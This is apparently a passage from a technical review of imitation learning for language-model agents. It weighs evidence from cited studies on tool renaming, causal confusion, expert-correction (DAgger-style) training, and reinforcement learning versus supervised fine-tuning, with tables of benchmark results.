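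### Renaming the actions

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, tested this view in 16 environments from two benchmarks, AgentBench and AgentGym. They changed only the action names an agent has to write, such as "click". One version used synonyms ("press") and another used meaningless symbols ("z2"). The tasks stayed the same, as did each action's effect and its description in the prompt. The environments rejected the old names.

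The most striking result came from AgentLM, a family of Llama 2 models fine-tuned on AgentBench traces. On WebShop, AgentLM-13B's score fell from 61.2 to 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with symbols. The score of GPT-3.5, which had no such training, rose from 46.0 to 56.4 with synonyms and 50.5 with symbols. But the comparison doesn't include Llama 2 before trace training, so some of the brittleness may come from the base model.

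The AgentGym experiments avoid this problem, because Gu and colleagues trained the students themselves and tested them before and after. These are the scores of Qwen3-8B on three environments with 200 tasks each:

| Environment | Training | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | before SFT | 46.0 | 47.0 | 52.0 |
| | after SFT | 51.0 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
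| SciWorld (science experiments) | before SFT | 60.1 | 55.3 | 50.8 |
| | after SFT | 86.2 | 67.1 | 59.5 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | before SFT | 10.8 | 13.3 | 14.6 |
| | after SFT | 86.4 | 80.4 | 84.7 |

On ALFWorld, SFT seems to have improved the model's score by five points with the old names and lowered it by 10.5 and 14.5 points with new ones. With 200 tasks, the gain could be noise, but the losses are less likely to be. On SciWorld, 45% of the gain from SFT remained when names were replaced with synonyms, and 33% remained when they were replaced with symbols. On WebShop, about 90% remained in both cases. The same model, trained in the same way, therefore learned mostly surface patterns on ALFWorld and mostly transferable skill on WebShop.

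Trained students often kept using names that no longer worked. In one WebShop run, the environment rejected "click" and told the agent to use "press", but the agent's next action was "click" again. On SciWorld with symbols, Qwen3-8B made an average of 6.7 calls with old names per task after SFT and almost none before. On ALFWorld with symbols, it made only 0.39 per task, but its score fell by 13.5 points. Something else caused most of that drop, unless a single rejected call was often enough to make a run fail.

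A collapse after renaming doesn't prove that an agent copied its traces, either. GPT-5-mini, which Gu and colleagues count as untrained, fell from 36.2 to 1.3 on AgentBench's WebShop when symbols replaced the original names. But renaming made little difference to trained students in SQLGym (database queries), and a trained Qwen3-8B did about as well with new names in BabyAI, a game of following instructions. Agent-FLAN, whose developers tried to separate learning a format from learning to reason, did slightly better with new names in two AgentBench environments, though it also collapsed on WebShop.

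Gu and colleagues suggest that students learn what tools do when there are few tools and many traces, but rely on the tools' names when there are many tools. This fits the results on SQLGym, which has one action format, and SciWorld, which has 26 actions. But AgentLM's worst collapse was on WebShop, which has only two actions.

They also measured how often agents chose the old name for an action when both names worked. On SciWorld, a trained Gemma model with 4 billion parameters used old names 7.7 times as often as new ones, compared with 0.9 times before training. On WebShop, the two AgentLM models tested showed no preference (1.00 and 0.93), which is odd given how badly AgentLM did when only the new names worked. But a score near 1 may not mean that an agent was indifferent between old and new names. The measure averages over two orders of listing the names, so an agent that always used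 whichever name came first would score about 1, and an agent that made no valid calls would too.

Llama 2 is also an old model. Ahmad and colleagues' newer student model lost only a few points when they moved it to a different harness.

### Changing what the tools mean

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied agents in open-world conditions, where tools and tasks change after training, and they changed more than names. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 6,050 clean solutions to answer questions about places in Beijing with 12 tools, such as one that finds a place's name from its phone number. SFT raised accuracy on 880 new questions from 29.3% to 82.3%. They then made various changes and measured how much of that accuracy remained. Most changes affected one tool at a time, so the table gives the range over three tools.

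| Change | Accuracy kept, before SFT | Accuracy kept, after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Tool gets a synonym as its name | 82–102% | 92–99% |
| Tool gets a random identifier as its name | 74–79% | 73–83% |
| Familiar name stays, but the description forbids its old use | 65–78% | 50–69% |
| Tool's response says to use a different tool | 78–80% | 59–79% |
| Tools depend on each other in the reverse order | 69% | 48% |

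Lv and colleagues conclude that SFT produces "brittle symbolic anchoring", meaning that the student ties its choices to familiar names. Their results for plain renaming hardly support this, since synonyms did little harm and random identifiers lowered the student's accuracy by about the same proportion as the untrained model's. The student did much worse when something familiar stayed in place but its meaning changed. For example, when a tool's response redirected it to another tool, it often treated the message as a successful result and made up an answer.

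One small result suggests that near matches to a known tool name are especially risky. The student kept 81% of its accuracy when a "1" was inserted into the name of the tool that looks up adult ticket prices, but 95% when the whole name was replaced with a synonym. Presumably the student wrote the old name because the altered one looked familiar.

Reversing the order of the tools also hurt a version of the model trained with RL, which kept 48% of its accuracy, the same as the SFT student. The RL model had trained on its own runs, so a lack of training on the states it reaches itself can't explain the loss. A model can learn a shortcut from any environment that never varies, whether or not it trains on an expert's traces.

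The remedies also differ from DAgger in that they don't need an expert to label states in which the student has gone wrong. Lv and colleagues replaced 30% of the training data with altered traces, including ones with renamed tools, unexpected responses and tasks that had become impossible. In the hardest case of the test with a familiar name and a new description, the student's loss of accuracy shrank from 50.4% to 4.1%. Tajdini and colleagues show the model the same task with two versions of the tool list and penalise it for choosing different tools. When they changed the interface in ways the agent had not trained on, its accuracy dropped by nearly 25%, and the penalty recovered 10.5%.

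### Causal confusion

A cue can also mislead the student when nobody changes the environment. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) give the example of a network that learns to drive from camera images that include the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. The light predicts the human's braking very well, but a network that brakes only when the light is on will never start to brake. They call it causal confusion when an imitator relies on something that merely accompanies the right action.

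Extra information can make an imitator perform worse. De Haan and colleagues cite a simulated driving experiment that compared two networks, only one of which saw the car's past path. That network predicted the demonstrations better, but it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. Caccia and colleagues' web agent showed the same mismatch between predicting the expert and completing tasks.

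For an agent that works from its history, the easiest cue of this kind to rely on is its own last action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies this problem. Suppose an expert on a 50-turn repair task switches four times between reading files, editing and testing. The rule "do the same kind of thing as last turn" matches the expert on 45 of the 49 turns after the first, or 92%. But a student that follows this rule when acting on its own starts reading files and never stops. The student that paged through the same few files for 29 turns behaved much like this, though nobody has shown that it had learned such a rule.

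De Haan and colleagues argue that when imitators do badly in states they reach themselves, the cause is often causal confusion. Spencer and colleagues reply that causal confusion is itself "simply another manifestation of covariate shift". The student can see everything that matters in these examples, so ordinary behaviour cloning would find the right rule given enough sufficiently varied data and a capable enough student. The two sides disagree less than this suggests, because both say that the student picks a cue that works in the expert's states and that its own actions then make the cue unreliable.

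### What the expert knew and the student doesn't

More expert traces can't always fix the problem, because the expert may know something that the traces don't record. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a game with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that is trained on these games but not told where the prize was learns, correctly, that the box the expert opens always contains it. When the model plays, it can only pick a box at random, but it then predicts a prize with certainty, because it treats its own guess as an informed expert's choice.

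In the date example, suppose the traces came from the library's maintainer, who remembers that the old copy is dead code and usually opens the right file straight away. Without that knowledge, the student opens the old copy by chance, then treats its choice of file as evidence that the bug is there.

Let $\theta$ be the file with the bug, $a$ the file opened and $o$ the result of a test after an edit. A model that treats its own action as the expert's computes

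$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a),$$

while a model that knows it was guessing should leave out the middle factor:

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that the model chose $a$ without knowing $\theta$. Suppose the two files are equally likely at first, the maintainer opens the right one 95% of the time, and an edit to the right file still fails the test 20% of the time. An edit to the wrong file always fails. The student edits the old copy and the test fails:

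| | Treats its guess as the expert's choice | Knows it was guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the bug is in this file, before the test | 95% | 50% |
| After one failed test | 79% | 17% |
| After two failed tests | 43% | 4% |

So the student may keep working on the wrong file after a failure that should have made it look elsewhere. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the same pattern in ordinary text generation. A model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper guesses "Maxwell", then treats its own guess as fact in the text that follows.

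Strictly speaking, this isn't covariate shift, because the right action changes while the state stays the same. The student should edit the old copy if the maintainer opened it but look elsewhere if the student itself did, and the visible text can be identical in both cases. Training on the student's own runs would still help, because it teaches the student how unreliable its guesses are. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022), Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues prove that imitators trained on their own states learn to recover from early mistakes in problems like this, where the history gradually reveals what the expert knew. Those trained only on recorded traces often "latch" onto their past actions and repeat them. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions removes the delusion.

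How common this is among language-model agents depends on the expert. An expert model usually gets the same prompt as the student, and its traces show most of what it looked up. But a large expert may also remember the codebase from pretraining, which a small student can't. Some training methods create hidden knowledge on purpose, as Hu and colleagues did when they removed hints before training. The problem should be smaller where the environment soon reveals what the expert knew. Ortega and colleagues note that it largely disappears when the observations identify the task. In software repair, an error message that names the right file gives the student much of this information.

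### What does a renamed tool show about drift?

Renaming a tool imposes a shift from outside, whereas the covariate shift in dispute comes from the agent's own actions. An agent can be vulnerable to one and not the other. A student's mistakes don't change the tools' names, so a student that relies on those names can still use them after 40 turns of mistakes. When AgentLM-13B fails a WebShop task with the original names, its dependence on those names can hardly be the reason. For the same reason, the collapse after renaming does little to explain why students do worse than their experts on ordinary benchmarks, where both use the same interface.

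Renaming does support one premise of the drift view, that a student can look competent in the expert's states and still have learned a rule that fails outside them. The student's own actions can take it to where the rule fails if the rule is based on a cue that depends on those actions, such as the type of action it took last turn or the file it chose to open. Such a rule can break down even in an environment that never changes. Tool names and the order of search results are not cues of this kind, because they don't depend on what the student did earlier.

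The two kinds of shift can also occur in the same run. Lv and colleagues point out that a change at one step enters the history and affects every later decision. In Gu and colleagues' WebShop run, the new name caused the agent's first rejected "click", but by the next turn the history also contained that rejected call. The agent's repetition of the call could come from a fixed habit or from self-conditioning on the earlier error.

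Researchers could separate these explanations by deleting the rejected calls from the history and letting the student choose again. If it wrote "click" just as often, the mistake would come from the name it learned in training. If it switched to "press", its own earlier errors would have kept the mistake going. A broader test would take many students trained on different traces and measure how much each one's performance drops when tools are renamed. Researchers would then compare that drop with how much more each student errs in states it reaches itself than in the expert's states. If the students that lost most from renaming also did worst in their own states, renaming tools would be an easy way to predict drift. If the two losses were unrelated, an agent made robust to new interfaces could still do badly after its first mistake.

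## Whether training on the agent's own states repairs the failures

If drift causes the failures, a student should learn more from expert answers in states it reached itself than from an equal amount of additional expert traces. Three research groups have run comparisons close to this one on language-model agents. In all three, students trained on expert answers in their own states did better, usually by a few percentage points. But the students being compared also differed in other ways, some of which could explain much of the gain.

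### Three comparisons

Lauffer and colleagues started with a 32-billion-parameter student that, after training on 2,000 traces by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 31.2% of SWE-bench Verified. To make each "correction", as they call it, they let the student begin a new task and handed the run to Claude at a random turn between 0 and 30. They kept the run if the final patch passed the tests. The student's turns stayed in the history, but only Claude's turns counted towards the training loss.

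The student solved 36.0% of tasks with 3,000 added expert traces, 39.0% with 961 corrections and 961 expert traces, and 40.0% with 961 corrections and 2,000 expert traces. Both mixtures contained fewer than 3,000 runs. In early experiments, a mixture also worked better than corrections alone.

Li and colleagues followed the original DAgger more closely, mixing student and expert turns at random within each run. They ran five rounds of 512 tasks each and compared the result with ordinary SFT on the same expert's traces. The students had 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the expert was a 30-billion-parameter coding model.

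*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (Ye et al., 2026) examines how a developer should spend further expert effort once a student has trained on some expert traces. The expert took over a student's run at a random turn, continued for a fixed number of turns, and then stopped, whether or not the task was finished. The experiments covered HotpotQA (questions that need several Wikipedia searches), 70 command-line tasks, and ALFWorld's household chores. The baseline was the best of several students trained on increasingly large sets of full expert traces.

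| Test | Expert traces only | With expert answers in the student's states | Gain in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair, 32B (Lauffer and colleagues) | 36.0% | 40.0% | 4.0 | −2.0 to 10.0 |
| Software repair, 4B (Li and colleagues) | 22.9% | 27.3% | 4.4 | −1.2 to 10.0 |
| Software repair, 8B (Li and colleagues) | 23.4% | 29.8% | 6.4 | 0.7 to 12.1 |
| HotpotQA (Ye and colleagues) | | | 0.50 | 0.14 to 0.86 |
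| Command-line tasks (Ye and colleagues) | | | 5.43 | 0.43 to 10.41 |
| ALFWorld (Ye and colleagues) | | | 1.12 | −1.49 to 3.82 |

The intervals for software repair are based only on the number of tasks (500 for Lauffer and colleagues, 466 for Li and colleagues). They treat the two students' results as independent, which makes them too wide because both students attempted the same tasks. If the two 32-billion-parameter students had disagreed on a fifth of the tasks, the interval for the first row would be 0.1 to 7.9 points. But none of the intervals accounts for random variation between training runs, and a second run on the same data might score a point or two differently.

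Ye and colleagues picked both the continuation length for each row and the best rival after seeing the test results. The first choice inflates the scores for the corrections, and the second inflates those for the expert traces.

The command-line result is the most striking of the six. The winning student trained on 760 full traces and 760 continuations of at most three turns. It beat every student trained only on full traces, including one trained on 15,209. The expert's work for it cost 83% less than for the best of those students. But the benchmark has only 70 tasks, and the interval for the difference nearly reaches zero.

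### What share of the failures went away

Li and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter student failed 77.1% of tasks after SFT. DAgger-style training cut that failure rate by 4.4 points, or about 6% of the failures. It cut the 8-billion-parameter student's failure rate of 76.6% by 6.4 points, or about 8% of the failures. For Lauffer and colleagues' student, the reduction was 4.0 points from a failure rate of 64.0%, again about 6%.

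The experiments don't establish that drift accounts for 6% to 8% of failures and something else for the rest. Even if we take the experiments at face value, sampling error alone means drift's share could be anywhere from zero to about 13% at 4 billion parameters, and from 1% to 16% at 8 billion.

Drift could also cause more failures than this training removed, because Li and colleagues' students rarely got far from the expert's path while the data was being collected. The expert took every turn in the first round, 80% of turns in the second and 60% in each of the last three, so the student took only about 28% of turns overall. Even in the last three rounds, the student had a 1% chance of taking the next five turns. The run that Claude rescued in Lauffer and colleagues' example began with 29 turns by the student, and DAgger-style data of this kind would contain almost nothing like it.

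The retrained student also reaches new states and makes new mistakes there, which five rounds may not be enough to correct. Some of the remaining failures are on tasks the expert can't solve either, so imitating the expert wouldn't fix them. It is therefore fairer to compare the gain with the gap between the student and the expert than with all the remaining failures. If the expert solved 45% of the tasks, for example, the 4.4-point gain would close a fifth of that gap.

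But the same numbers could also make drift seem more important than it is, because an expert's answer in a state the student reached may teach the student a missing skill as well as how to recover.

Li and colleagues' other method slightly weakens the case for covariate shift as the explanation. In this version, the student works alone for up to 40 turns and the expert then finishes the run, so the histories are much more like those the student meets in use. If the missing states were the main problem, this version should have done at least as well as the turn-by-turn mixture. It solved 24.5% and 27.3% of tasks, which is better than SFT but 2.8 and 2.5 points below the mixture. Those differences are within sampling error. Still, the mixture gained nearly three times as much over SFT at 4 billion parameters, even though both versions reduced the student's divergence from the expert to about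 the same level.

### Filtering and the amount of data

Li and colleagues built their two training sets differently, which seriously confounds their comparison. For SFT, they kept only expert runs whose patch passed the tests, which left 684 traces from 2,338 tasks. For DAgger-style training, they kept any run that ended in a valid submission, correct or not, from up to 2,560 runs. They report comparing the methods at matched sample budgets, but the SFT student still had only 684 distinct runs to learn from.

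So the DAgger-style student was trained on more runs, including the expert's work on hard tasks that were missing from the SFT student's data. This could matter a lot, since Ahmad and colleagues' student scored 7.5 points higher when they kept failed expert runs in its training set, with no change in who produced the states. The DAgger-style and SFT students were also trained with different learning rates.

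A good control would run five rounds in which the expert takes every turn, with the same loose filter and learning rate. Li and colleagues' first round already used this setup, but running all five would be fairly resource-intensive. If the control scored 27%, the student's states would have contributed nothing to the gain, whereas a score of 23% would mean they contributed nearly all of it.

Lauffer and colleagues applied the same filters to both kinds of data, so their comparison is cleaner on this point. They kept only runs that passed the tests, and removed any with the same action three times in a row or 20 or more file-reading commands in a row. Their gain depended on the second filter, even though it removed only 3.6% of runs at 32 billion parameters. Without it, the score fell from 40.0% to 36.4%, about the same as training on expert traces without any corrections.

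That result is odd if drift is the problem. A run in which the student reads files 20 times in a row before the expert steps in is very far from the expert's path, so it should have been among the most useful examples. The loss ignored the student's turns, so the student wasn't being taught to loop. Lauffer and colleagues attribute the harm to the effect of many near-identical actions on training, which makes sense for turns that count towards the loss, but less sense for the student's turns here. The drop could also be partly noise.

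The filter removed the clearest examples of how to get out of a loop, and the trained student kept looping. By GPT-5's labels, about 28 of the 500 test runs ended in loops after training on expert traces, compared with about 29 after training on the best mixture.

### Harder states and later handovers

Corrections may also help because they direct the expert's effort to harder tasks. Lauffer and colleagues' procedure discards a run if the student finishes before the randomly chosen handover to the expert. A student run of 10 turns has about a one-in-three chance of reaching the handover, while a run of more than 30 turns always reaches it. Ye and colleagues point out that this gives more weight to tasks on which the student takes longer. Those tasks are probably harder, and a student might learn more from them even if an expert had completed them alone.

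Evidence on whether this matters is mixed. Ye and colleagues continued only the runs the student had failed and kept only the continuations that succeeded. Compared with continuing all runs to the end, accuracy fell by 0.48 points on HotpotQA (interval 0.13 to 0.83) and by 1.40 points on ALFWorld, where the interval includes zero. But this selection also cut the training text roughly in half, so each example may well have been more useful.

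Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) show the benefit of hard cases more clearly in *LLM4Cov*. Their agent writes test programs for computer chip designs and revises them using feedback from a simulator, which measures how much of the design each program exercises. They had the student write several drafts and asked the expert to revise the worst, the middle, the best, or a random one. With equal numbers of simulator calls and training examples, training on revisions of the worst draft produced the best student.

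*Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) concentrates the expert's help even more. The expert reads a whole run and corrects only the earliest error, and the student continues from the corrected step. This keeps the data very close to the student's own states and also targets the one decision where the student most needs help. A gain would therefore show that well-chosen corrections work, but not that drift caused the failures.

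If errors push the student further off course with every turn, corrections that start later should help more. Lauffer and colleagues grouped their corrections by the turn at which Claude took over, and trained a student for each group on 372 of its corrections and 372 expert traces.

| Turn of the handover | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 31.0% |
| 7 to 15 | 32.4% |
| 16 to 30 | 32.6% |

They conclude that later handovers help more. The three students' scores span 1.6 points, or eight tasks out of 500, and with this many tasks a difference of up to about six points could easily be chance. All three scored within 1.4 points of the 31.2% they started from, so the training sets were probably too small to test the idea.

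### The expert's words in the student's history

One confound could instead hide part of the benefit. An expert's correction changes the student's wording as well as its decision. Ishmam and Marino found that in raw corrections of a web agent, the action tokens accounted for only a few percent of the training loss, so training mostly pushed the student to write like the expert.

They therefore showed the expert examples of the student's writing and had it rewrite the failed steps in that style. They also changed the loss to give more weight to reasoning that made the right action more likely. Their students gained 5.5 to 10.7 points over several alternatives. Some of those alternatives also trained on student states, using an expert's edits of the student's failures, so the states can't explain the whole gain. Experiments with ordinary corrections may therefore underestimate what a student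 could learn in its own states.

*PivotOPD* (2026) deals with wording more directly. The expert provides the right action at a decisive mistake and for a few turns after it, and the student writes those turns itself, using the action as a hint. The student then trains on its own text with the hint removed. This separates the expert's decision from the expert's style, but the method adds these examples to ordinary RL, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the states.

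### Changing only the states

The cleanest experiment comes from robotics. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) compared equal numbers of expert labels from different states, on a task where a robot has to retrieve an object from a dense pile.

| Expert labels | In the expert's states | In states the student helped to reach | Gain in points | 95% interval |
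|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26,373 | 66.7% | 87.8% | 21.1 | 18.3 to 23.9 |
| 111,555 | 78.8% | 90.7% | 11.9 | 9.5 to 14.4 |

With the smaller budget, labeling the student's states instead of the expert's removed 63% of the failures. Collecting over four times as many labels in the expert's states helped much less. We would expect this if drift were the main cause of failure, but no measurement on software agents has shown an effect nearly as large.

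The contrast fits the argument that pretraining already covers many off-expert states, since a robot controller presumably wasn't trained on thousands of accounts of people dropping things and picking them up again. It could also mean that the robot's task requires less skill. A student that can already do a task can fail only through something like drift, while a small model repairing software also fails for other reasons.

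Among studies of language models, Zhao, Xin and colleagues' *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) comes closest to changing only the states. They trained a student with 0.6 billion parameters on mathematics, using an expert's probabilities for every next token. The preceding text came from either the expert or the student, while the loss and the number of training steps stayed the same. They trained on solutions of up to 128 or 4,096 tokens. Using the student's text raised accuracy by an average of 1.80 points across all comparisons and 3.55 points in those with the 4,096-token limit, so the gain was larger where mistakes could accumulate over more tokens.

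This is decent evidence for a modest effect. Changing the loss instead, so that it averages over the student's choices rather than the expert's, gained 2.45 points. Papers that switch from SFT to distillation on the student's runs usually change both the loss and the training states. The student here was also solving problems on its own, with no tools and no files to damage.

Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison with their chip-testing agent. The expert revised either the student's drafts or its own, with the same number of simulator calls and examples and the same rule for picking out weak drafts. The student learned more from revisions of its own drafts. Both groups contained weak drafts, so this is some evidence against the explanation that student states help only because they are difficult, though the student's worst drafts were probably still worse than the expert's. There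 was also very little room for drift, because the agent saw only the current draft and its feedback, and each training example came from the second attempt.

### A case where expert traces did better

Training a student on expert actions for the states it reaches itself doesn't always beat training it on the expert's traces. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 4 31B review every turn of a student's runs and supply a better action wherever it found a mistake. They compared students trained on these corrected actions with students trained on the same expert's traces, in airline and retail customer service and on the shopping site WebShop.

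| Task and student | Before training | Expert traces | Corrected actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service, Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5% | 50.4% | 35.9% |
| Customer service, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4% | 53.8% | 49.7% |
| Customer service, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8% | 53.3% | 52.1% |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1% | 19.1% | 54.6% |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1% | 16.4% | 59.2% |
| WebShop, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 24.3% | 15.0% | 31.6% |

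In customer service, training on expert traces worked better than training on corrected actions for all three students, with the largest gap for the weakest. That student solved only a quarter of the tasks at the start, so it probably benefited more from examples of whole tasks done properly than from corrections to its own mistakes. The result is more surprising because the expert had access to the reference solution and grading criteria when it made corrections, but not when it produced its own traces.

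On WebShop, students trained on the corrected actions scored 17 to 43 points higher than students trained on the expert traces. Much of that gap arose because the expert traces left every student worse than before training. Something in the traces taught the students to keep searching for new items until they ran out of turns. Training on the corrected actions gained 7 to 17 points over the untrained students, so the value of student states does not account for the whole gap.

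Zeng and colleagues' main experiment varied the content of the labels. They kept the same student states and mistakes but also trained the student to write the expert's explanation of what had gone wrong. Success rose by a further 8.4 points on average. This gain was larger than any in software repair, and none of it came from new states, which suggests that what the expert teaches in a state can matter as much as the choice of state.

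### One expert action or several

If the student failed only because it hadn't learned the right next action in unfamiliar states, a single expert action per correction, as in DAgger, should help. Ye and colleagues varied how many turns the expert took, and the changes in accuracy since the first round of training can be calculated from the differences they report.

| Turns the expert took | HotpotQA | Command-line tasks | ALFWorld |
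|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.14 | −0.11 | −0.61 |
| 2 | +1.55 | not tested | not tested |
| 3 | +1.65 | +7.65 | +0.14 |
| 5 | same as to the end | not tested | +2.19 |
| To the end of the task | +1.62 | +8.24 | +3.96 |

On HotpotQA, one or two expert turns gave most of the benefit. On ALFWorld, adding 2,048 single expert actions in the student's own states had no measurable effect, and gains appeared only as the expert continued for more turns. The single-turn result on command-line tasks is harder to interpret because those students trained on half as many full traces as the student they are compared with. Replacing 760 full traces with 760 single expert actions caused almost no loss in performance.

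A recovery often takes several steps. After an agent has put the wrong object in the fridge, one right action still leaves it in an unfamiliar situation, and it needs to know what to do next. But longer corrections also contain more text to learn from, and they become more like ordinary expert traces with each turn because the expert soon returns to its own way of doing the task. So the results on HotpotQA and the command-line tasks, where two or three turns were enough, are better evidence for drift than the result on ALFWorld.

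### The student's own states without an expert

The student can also train on its own successful runs, which consist entirely of states it reaches itself and require no expert effort. Lauffer and colleagues tried this, using the same tests and repetition filter. It made little or no difference to their 7-billion-parameter student and severely reduced the score of the 32-billion-parameter one.

Their experiment with the student's part of each correction supports the same conclusion. When they included those turns in the loss, the larger student solved 31.8% of tasks, almost exactly its starting rate, instead of 40.0%. Both versions used the same runs, all of which had ended in a working patch, but the student now also learned to repeat the turns it had taken before Claude stepped in, many of which had presumably contributed nothing.

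So training a student on its own states isn't enough. This doesn't refute the drift view, in which the student lacks good actions in those states. The student's own runs supply only actions it was already likely to take. But the result does rule out the simpler idea that a student will improve just by becoming more familiar with those states.

A student can learn from its own actions if something picks out the good ones precisely enough. Once Zhang and colleagues' student had become about as good as its expert, they had it revise its own worst drafts and kept only the revision that improved each draft most. The student's pass rate rose from 67.0% to 69.2%, compared with 63.9% for the expert. The gain is small for a benchmark of 83 designs, but the student did not get worse. The simulator scored each revision, whereas the tests in software repair show only whether the whole run succeeded,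 and a run can succeed despite 20 wasted turns.

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) proposes another source of information, the results of the agent's own actions. The agent tries its own actions at points along expert traces and observes the results, without any reward. It then learns either to predict those results or to explain why another choice would have been better. In the date example, it would open the old copy, edit it, and learn that the crash persists.

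Training on the results of the student's own actions could reduce the harm from drift without expert answers in off-expert states, if the harm arises because the student doesn't know what its mistakes lead to. But most of the states this training covers are close to the expert's path, because it starts from the expert traces. To compare it with DAgger, researchers could give two students the same off-expert states, show one the expert's next action and the other the result of its own action, and measure how often each recovers from deliberately inserted mistakes.

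## Whether reinforcement learning wins because it trains on the agent's own states

Reinforcement learning (RL) also trains the student on its own states, without an expert to label them. Defenders of the drift view can cite cases where RL beats SFT as support, but RL differs from SFT in four ways at once: whose states the student trains on, what signal it gets in those states, whether failed runs are used in training, and how far training moves the student from the initial model.

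### Four differences at once

SFT changes the student's weights in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_E,\; a \sim \pi_E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big],$$

which makes the expert's actions more likely in the expert's states. In its simplest form, RL uses

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\theta,\; a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big].$$

The advantage $A$ measures how well the run went compared with others. In GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, the student attempts the same task several times. Run $i$ earns reward $r_i$, and its advantage is

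$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{sd}(r)}.$$

If two of eight attempts to fix the date bug pass the tests, every action in those two attempts gets an advantage of 1.73, and every action in the other six gets −0.58.

RL's reward carries much less information than an expert's answer. Suppose the student has just edited the old copy of the date file. If an expert supplied the next action, SFT would train the student on every token of it. RL provides one number for the whole run, and the student has to happen to try a good action before RL can make that action more likely. When every attempt in a group fails, all the advantages are zero and the student learns nothing from the task. If the student has a 5% chance of solving each task, this happens in 66% of groups of eight attempts.

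RL also learns from failures. It makes the actions in the six failed runs less likely, which discourages the edit to the old copy but also any sensible searches that came before it. SFT on passing traces leaves failures out, and when developers do keep failed runs for SFT, as Ahmad and colleagues did, the student learns to imitate them.

The last difference between SFT and RL is how far each shifts the model's output distribution. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that SFT shifted it further when models learned a new task, and made them forget more. RL stays closer to the original model because it trains on the model's own outputs.

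A short calculation shows why that could happen. If the original model gives successful answers a total probability of $p$, the closest model in KL divergence that always succeeds keeps those answers in their original proportions and drops the rest. Its distance from the original is $\ln(1/p)$, or 1.6 if $p$ is 20%. An expert might instead solve every task in a style that the original model would use once in 1,000 attempts. A student that copies this style perfectly also solves every task, but its distance from the original is at least $\ln(1000)$, or 6.9.

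A student's distance from the original model matters because SFT on flawless traces may erode recovery skills learned in pretraining. If RL preserves those skills, the RL student will recover better from its mistakes even if RL taught it nothing about recovery. If training on its own text keeps a student close to the original model, switching the student to its own states also changes that distance, unless researchers control it separately.

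### "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

The best-known comparison, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu et al., 2025), found that SFT models did well on tasks like those in training but often failed when the instructions or observations changed. SFT models that were then trained with RL handled those changes better.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced SFT's failure and traced it to the training prompts. They used a card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In Sokoban, the training prompts always named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", and the tests used other names. These are success rates for their Qwen model:

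| Training | Original commands | New commands (three kinds) | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| SFT on answers, varied commands | 91% | 84–92% | 9% |
| SFT with written reasoning | 100% | 22–80% | 28% |
| SFT with reasoning, varied commands | 100% | 97–100% | 40% |
| RL after a short SFT stage | 90% | 55–76% | 10% |

The student that scored zero with new commands could still play the game. Lin and colleagues tested it on a version whose prompt specified numbers as commands but whose scorer accepted only the old words, and it succeeded in 93% of games. It had learned to ignore a part of the prompt that never changed in training. Varying the commands during training fixed this, and written reasoning helped with harder puzzles.

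They also tried penalties that kept the SFT student close to its original weights or output probabilities. These helped with new commands, though less than varied prompts did. So distance from the original model may explain some of SFT's weakness here, but the narrow training data explain more.

However, the RL training in this comparison was unusual because, in Sokoban, it rewarded the agent for making the same move as the expert rather than for solving the puzzle. This combines RL's update rule with an imitation target, so RL's lower scores are weak evidence about RL that rewards success.

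The amount of data matters too. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems and tested it on 12 general reasoning tasks. RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct answer per problem did worse, but RL had used eight attempts per problem. When SFT used as many answers as RL had, about 138,000, it generalised about as well. SFT did better than RL when 90% of the answers came from the RL-trained model and 10% from a larger model.

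About 98,000 of the 138,000 answers were wrong. SFT trained the model to imitate these too, and its general reasoning still improved, so SFT could match RL here without penalising failures. Hou and colleagues suggest that wrong answers often contain correct intermediate steps.

Some of RL's gain may also come from better answer formatting. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, RL raised the score from 9.2 to 45.7, while a student trained by SFT on the larger model's answers scored 1.1. Guessing would score about 10, so the SFT student probably often failed to answer in a form the scoring program could read. This test accounts for about 3 of the 10 points RL gained on average.

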